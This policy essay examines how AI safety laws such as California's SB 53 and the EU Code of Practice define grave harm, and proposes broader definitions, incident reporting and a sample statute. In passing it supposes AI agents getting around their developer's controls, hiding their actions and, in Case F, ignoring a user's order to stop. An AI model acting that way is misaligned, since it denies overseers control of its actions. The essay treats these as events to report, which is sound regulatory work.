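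A court may also read an open-ended clause broadly. A 2018 procurement law defines supply chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's use of this law to exclude Anthropic from parts of its supply chain, although the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, on the Institute for Law & AI's website, argues that nearly any deliberate design choice could count as manipulation under that reading.

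Those laws can add years to a prison sentence or make a company lose its government business. Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses, and SB 53's penalties are civil. They apply to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and broken promises, so the act doesn't fine a developer merely because its model causes a disaster. Fair notice is a good reason to define duties that carry fines precisely, but it does little to justify limiting what developers study.

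Banking offers the best evidence about limited attention. US banks and other financial businesses, such as casinos and money transmitters, must report transactions they have reason to suspect involve crime, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. A 2018 survey of banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives AI incident reports, also handles earthquakes and wildfires. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas thousands of financial businesses file reports. Staff can also sort reports by urgency, and Singer and colleagues count the sorting method among the early design choices that will matter for years.

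Corporate disclosure offers evidence that open-ended duties lead to paper compliance. Since 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required public companies to describe their main risks in annual reports, without giving them a list. Many responded with pages of generic warnings, and in 2020 the commission told companies with risk sections longer than 15 pages to add a summary. Companies have likewise narrowed the EU's open list of AI risks when using it. But the accounting researcher John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that companies facing greater risks disclosed more about them, so an open duty can produce useful information as well as generic warnings.

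California's record seems to support the political premise, since Governor Newsom vetoed the broader bill, SB 1047, and signed the narrower SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of the state's members of Congress had intervened over SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that even SB 53 lost some of its provisions after industry lobbying.

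However, the two bills differed in much more than their definitions of harm. R Street, a free-market think tank, quotes Newsom's objection that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI, wherever people used it. A shorter list of harms would not have answered that objection. The Senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53 (California Assembly, 2025) is also weak evidence, because senators voted before the bill required companies to publish safety frameworks.

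Which proposals can pass also changes with events. In September 2026, Newsom revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). By December 1, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on his administration's November recommendations, and he planned an executive order to help agencies prepare for laws that had not yet passed (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

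### Alternative conditions

The simplest fix is to stop requiring an outcome to meet every condition. In the invented example from the first section, only 252 of 1,000 grave outcomes met all five conditions. The table keeps the same pass rates and independence assumption but varies how many conditions an outcome must meet.

| Rule | Outcomes covered |
|---|---|
| All five conditions | 252 |
| Severity and any three of the other four | 591 |
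| Severity and any one of the other four | 797 |
| Severity alone | 800 |

Relaxing a single condition more than doubles the coverage. By the third row, the four conditions other than severity exclude only three outcomes, so a drafter might as well delete those conditions. None of these rules would cover case E, in which people hand their work to AI, because it fails the severity condition.

A workable harm definition has to keep severity as a requirement. SB 53 requires both a large harm and a listed kind of conduct, but the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the law joins these conditions with "or". Under the summary's wording, any model that evaded its user's control would pose a catastrophic risk, even if the consequences were trivial.

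A definition based on severity alone would cover case C, the supervised blackout, because 300 people die. But engineers need specific scenarios to test, and "anything that kills more than 50 people" does not give them any. A law could still require every developer to examine the listed scenarios of weapons, crimes and loss of control first, without limiting the assessment to them.

### Counting across incidents and over time

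To cover Case B, with its 6,000 deaths spread over 2,000 hospitals and two years, a definition would need to add up harms from separate incidents. It could total each developer's harms over any 12-month period, as the Future of Life Institute's model liability bill would.

Adding up the deaths also makes the harm easier to detect. Suppose each hospital has about 200 deaths a year without the model. Chance moves that number up or down by about 14, so nobody would notice the 1.5 deaths the model adds. The 2,000 hospitals together have about 400,000 deaths a year, and chance moves that total by only about 630. The 3,000 extra deaths are nearly five times as large as that variation, and an analyst with all the data would probably see them.

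The painkiller Vioxx was a real case of this kind. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a safety officer at the US Food and Drug Administration, estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor who saw one in a patient taking Vioxx had little reason to blame the drug.

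A running total can also penalize a safer technology. US road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year. If self-driving cars replaced every human driver and cut deaths by 90%, they would still kill about 4,000 people a year, far more than any threshold discussed so far. The count therefore needs a baseline, such as the deaths the same activity would cause without AI. Developers would dispute the baseline, and customers would have to share data they may consider private.

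A government could itself collect data on some slow harms. In May 2026 the Governor of California (2026) announced an order that included closer tracking of hiring and payroll trends as an early warning of job losses. Payroll data, which no AI developer has, may reveal one of the causes of people losing influence over society, though they can't show whether that loss is happening.

### Measuring more than deaths and property

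The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which Emergo by UL quotes, includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on "society as a whole". This wording covers case E but doesn't specify what an assessor should measure.

British financial regulators have taken a more practical approach to a related problem since 2022 by requiring banks to identify their important services and set the longest tolerable disruption to each. A government could do the same for essential public functions, such as courts, elections and power supply, by deciding how long each could run without AI. It could then test this by switching the AI off for a day and seeing whether staff coped. If a court took a day to recover in 2027 and three months in 2032, officials would have a measure of growing dependence years before the end point of case E.

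Such drills cost money, and in a hospital they could be dangerous. They would also miss any case where officials could still do the work without AI but were unwilling to because rival states would get ahead. Deciding which functions are essential is a political judgment, so a legislature or an elected body would have to make it.

### A duty to search

Under an open list of risks, such as the one in the EU's Code of Practice, companies have to compile their own candidate risks, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes. A company then repeatedly analyzes and mitigates each risk it selects until the risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Each extra risk adds work, so companies have a reason to select few.

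Publishing the risks a company considered and rejected would weaken that incentive. If a company had to write one page on why it had excluded accidental war, outsiders could criticize its reasons. A public panel could also nominate, say, ten risks a year that every large developer had to address. The answers might still be formulaic, but readers could compare them across companies.

The Institute for Law & AI's proposed amendments to SB 53 include an open-ended duty to report incidents. Developers would report near misses and any other incident that, in their own opinion, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. Because the duty depends on what developers actually believe, they would not have to guess how a court would interpret that standard. A company could avoid reporting by taking care not to form an opinion, so the institute would also require developers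 to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

### Observable events and near misses

Aviation shows why near misses should be reported. In the fall of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew descended too early on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry.

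The Institute for Law & AI's highest priority is to make four kinds of event reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not anyone is hurt:

- unauthorized access to, changes to or copying of an unreleased model's weights
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure

A developer can observe each of these without estimating how much catastrophic risk has increased. The Hugging Face breach would have been reportable on two grounds. The blackout in case C would be reportable as a disruption of critical infrastructure, even though an operator approved the agent's actions. The hospital deaths in case B would probably not be reportable unless the developer considered them material to public health. The institute would also make individual deaths reportable, but only in connection with SB 53's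 existing categories of risk or with automated AI research.

The institute would also let the state investigate an incident, order the developer to answer questions, and send confidential alerts to other companies with the same weakness. Such an alert might have saved the TWA flight in 1974.

The main problem is the number of reports. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day, and in 1 of every 100,000 the agent gets around some control. That makes 10 reports a day, or 3,650 a year, most of them about something like an agent editing a file it was supposed to leave alone. The state could require immediate reports when a model reached outside systems or hid its actions, and a monthly count of the rest. The EU already varies its deadlines by type of incident. According to the law firm BCLP, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure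 and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. Bastians and Herbosch suggest protecting companies from sanctions if they report, as aviation does. In the US, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. An AI version would need similar limits, or a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting everything.

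### Categories that a regulator can update

A fixed list becomes outdated, as happened with fentanyl in US drug law. Chemists could slightly alter a banned molecule and sell a version that was not on the list. In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration used emergency powers to ban fentanyl-related substances as a class for two years. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2025.

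The Institute for Law & AI proposes letting California's Office of Emergency Services add categories of reportable incident by regulation. According to the California Assembly's July 2025 analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power over the definition of a large developer. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency-based laws on the grounds that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That argument also counts against a fixed list of harms, which is itself a prescriptive rule.

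An agency given the power to revise the list of harms could, under political pressure, add harms that suit the government of the day or remove ones that embarrass it. A legislature could let the agency only add harms, and have each addition expire after two years unless legislators confirmed it. It could also borrow the criteria that SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, sets for revising the definitions of models and developers. Those criteria favor definitions that a company can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify.

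### Separate definitions for separate duties

A law can use a broad definition of harm for assessment and a narrow one for fines. Much of the case for narrow definitions depends on the assumption that one definition must serve every purpose.

| Duty | Suitable breadth | Cost of including too much |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Any plausible route to a grave outcome | Staff time |
| Report | A fixed list of events, plus whatever the developer considers material | Paperwork for the company and the state |
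| Punish | Missing or false documents and unreported events on the fixed list | Unfair fines |

SB 53 already takes a small step toward a broader definition of harm. For reporting, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt. In the whistleblower section, it also counts if it damages property, and this broader definition helps determine which employees the act protects.

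The assessment duty is hard to enforce. Without the threat of a fine for a poor search for harms, a company can do a token one. But if the state can fine companies for poor searches, they are entitled to know what counts as a good one. A reasonable compromise is to punish companies that publish no search and leave the quality of searches to independent auditors, who would publish their criticism. That criticism might have little effect on a company whose customers don't care about it.

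### Causes, outcomes and dimensions

Assessors can use a taxonomy to organize their search for unlisted harms. Some taxonomies sort risks by cause. For example, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) catalogues sources of risk from general-purpose AI and ways to manage them. Engineers can act on a cause before anyone is hurt, but the same cause, such as a misread number, can have effects as minor as a spoiled recipe or as severe as a citywide blackout.

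The AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2024, is the best-known collection of such risks. They extracted 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks. Their causal taxonomy classifies each risk by three factors:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
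- **Timing:** whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

Each factor also has the option "other", so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The researchers found that 65% of the risks arose after deployment and only 10% before it. The Hugging Face breach arose largely from an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, so an assessor who noticed the 10% figure might have known to look harder for risks before deployment. But the three factors do not measure severity, so the hospital deaths in case B and a chatbot's spelling mistake are both classified as unintentional, caused by AI and post-deployment.

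Taxonomies of outcomes, such as the EU Code's types of risk, by contrast, include a harm however it comes about, so they are less likely to miss harms that arise through a new mechanism. They help less with prevention, because an engineer can't work out what to test just from knowing that public health could suffer.

Chin's 2025 approach describes each risk along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible values |
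|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional |
| Competency | The model succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both |
| Polarity | One agent or several |
| Linearity | A direct path to harm, or feedback and cascades |
| Reach | Harm to those involved or to outsiders |
| Order | A direct effect or a knock-on effect |

Chin applies them to six risks: weapons, cyber offense, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict.

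The dimensions allow 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 combinations. Going by the values in Chin's summary table, the six risks cover only 31 of them, even though some risks can take any value on a dimension. Many of the other 161 may be harmless or impossible, but one of them includes Case B, an unintentional failure by one AI model that directly harms the patients it serves. An assessor could have found it by trying to think of a harm for each empty combination.

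Both approaches can still leave risks out. Chin states that neither the six risks nor the seven dimensions are exhaustive. The MIT taxonomy can classify any conceivable risk, because anything can go under "other", but it doesn't ensure that anyone has thought of the risk. The repository's separate list of risk domains had no entry for risks from interacting AI agents until a later update. None of Chin's dimensions measures severity, so a drafter would still need to set a threshold.

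### A sample definition

The draft below combines several of these repairs. Its numbers are illustrative, and a legislature would have to negotiate its own.

A grave AI harm is any of the following outcomes, if general-purpose AI models materially contribute to it, whether they come from one developer or several:

1. More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. Alternatively, more than 1,000 in any 12 months from one developer's models, beyond the number that the same activity would cause without AI.
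2. More than $1 billion in any 12 months in stolen or damaged property or in losses from interrupted services. Interruption losses below $1,000 per victim do not count.
3. The loss, for at least a year, of people's practical ability to run or correct an essential public function without AI.

An outcome counts whether or not anyone intended it, supervised the model or broke a law. Developers must assess weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as routes to such outcomes, search for other routes, and publish the ones they rejected. They must also report the institute's four kinds of event, even if no harm results. Fines apply only to missing or false documents and unreported events.

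Two trivial cases test the draft for false inclusion:

- **Case F.** An office agent ignores its user's order to stop and sends 200 duplicate meeting invitations.
- **Case G.** An update slows a chatbot down, and 100 million people each lose 30 seconds a day for a year.

The table shows whether each text would require a developer to assess the risk. "If selected" means the developer must consider the risk but decides for itself whether it is systemic.

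| Case | SB 53 | *Preparedness Framework* | EU Code | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pathogen, 400 deaths | Yes, if the help is expert-level and not public | Yes, since a similar attack could kill thousands | Yes | Yes |
| B: hospital model, 6,000 deaths | No | Probably not | If selected | Yes, if the deaths exceed the baseline |
| C: supervised blackout, 300 deaths | No | No | If selected | Yes |
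| D: war by false alarm | No | Probably not | Doubtful, since the AI Act exempts purely military systems | Yes |
| E: work handed to AI | No | Probably not | If selected | Yes, by the third outcome |
| F: duplicate invitations | No | No | No | No |
| G: slow chatbot | No | No | No | No |

The $1,000 floor is there to exclude Case G. The users lose about 304 million hours in total, worth $6 billion at $20 an hour, and a lawyer could call the slowdown an interrupted service. But each person loses only about three hours, or $61. The floor also creates a false exclusion, because an outage that cost 5 million small traders $500 each would not count, despite doing $2.5 billion of damage.

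The result for case B depends on the choice of baseline. If the hospital model caused 3,000 deaths a year and prevented 4,000 others, the draft would not count it as a grave harm. Someone who thinks lives saved can't cancel out other people's deaths would count the 3,000 separately, but would then need another way to exclude a much safer fleet of cars from the definition.

The draft covers all five grave cases, but this is weak evidence that it is good, because its conditions were chosen with those cases in view. A fairer test would use cases written by someone who had not seen the draft. It already misses one case from an earlier section, in which a government lawfully buys data on everyone's movements and uses AI to build a profile of each citizen. Nobody would die, no property would be damaged, and officials could still run every public function without AI. Adding a fourth outcome, for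 serious violations of the rights of more than a million people, might cover this case, but a company would then have to judge whether a practice that the law allows violates anyone's rights.
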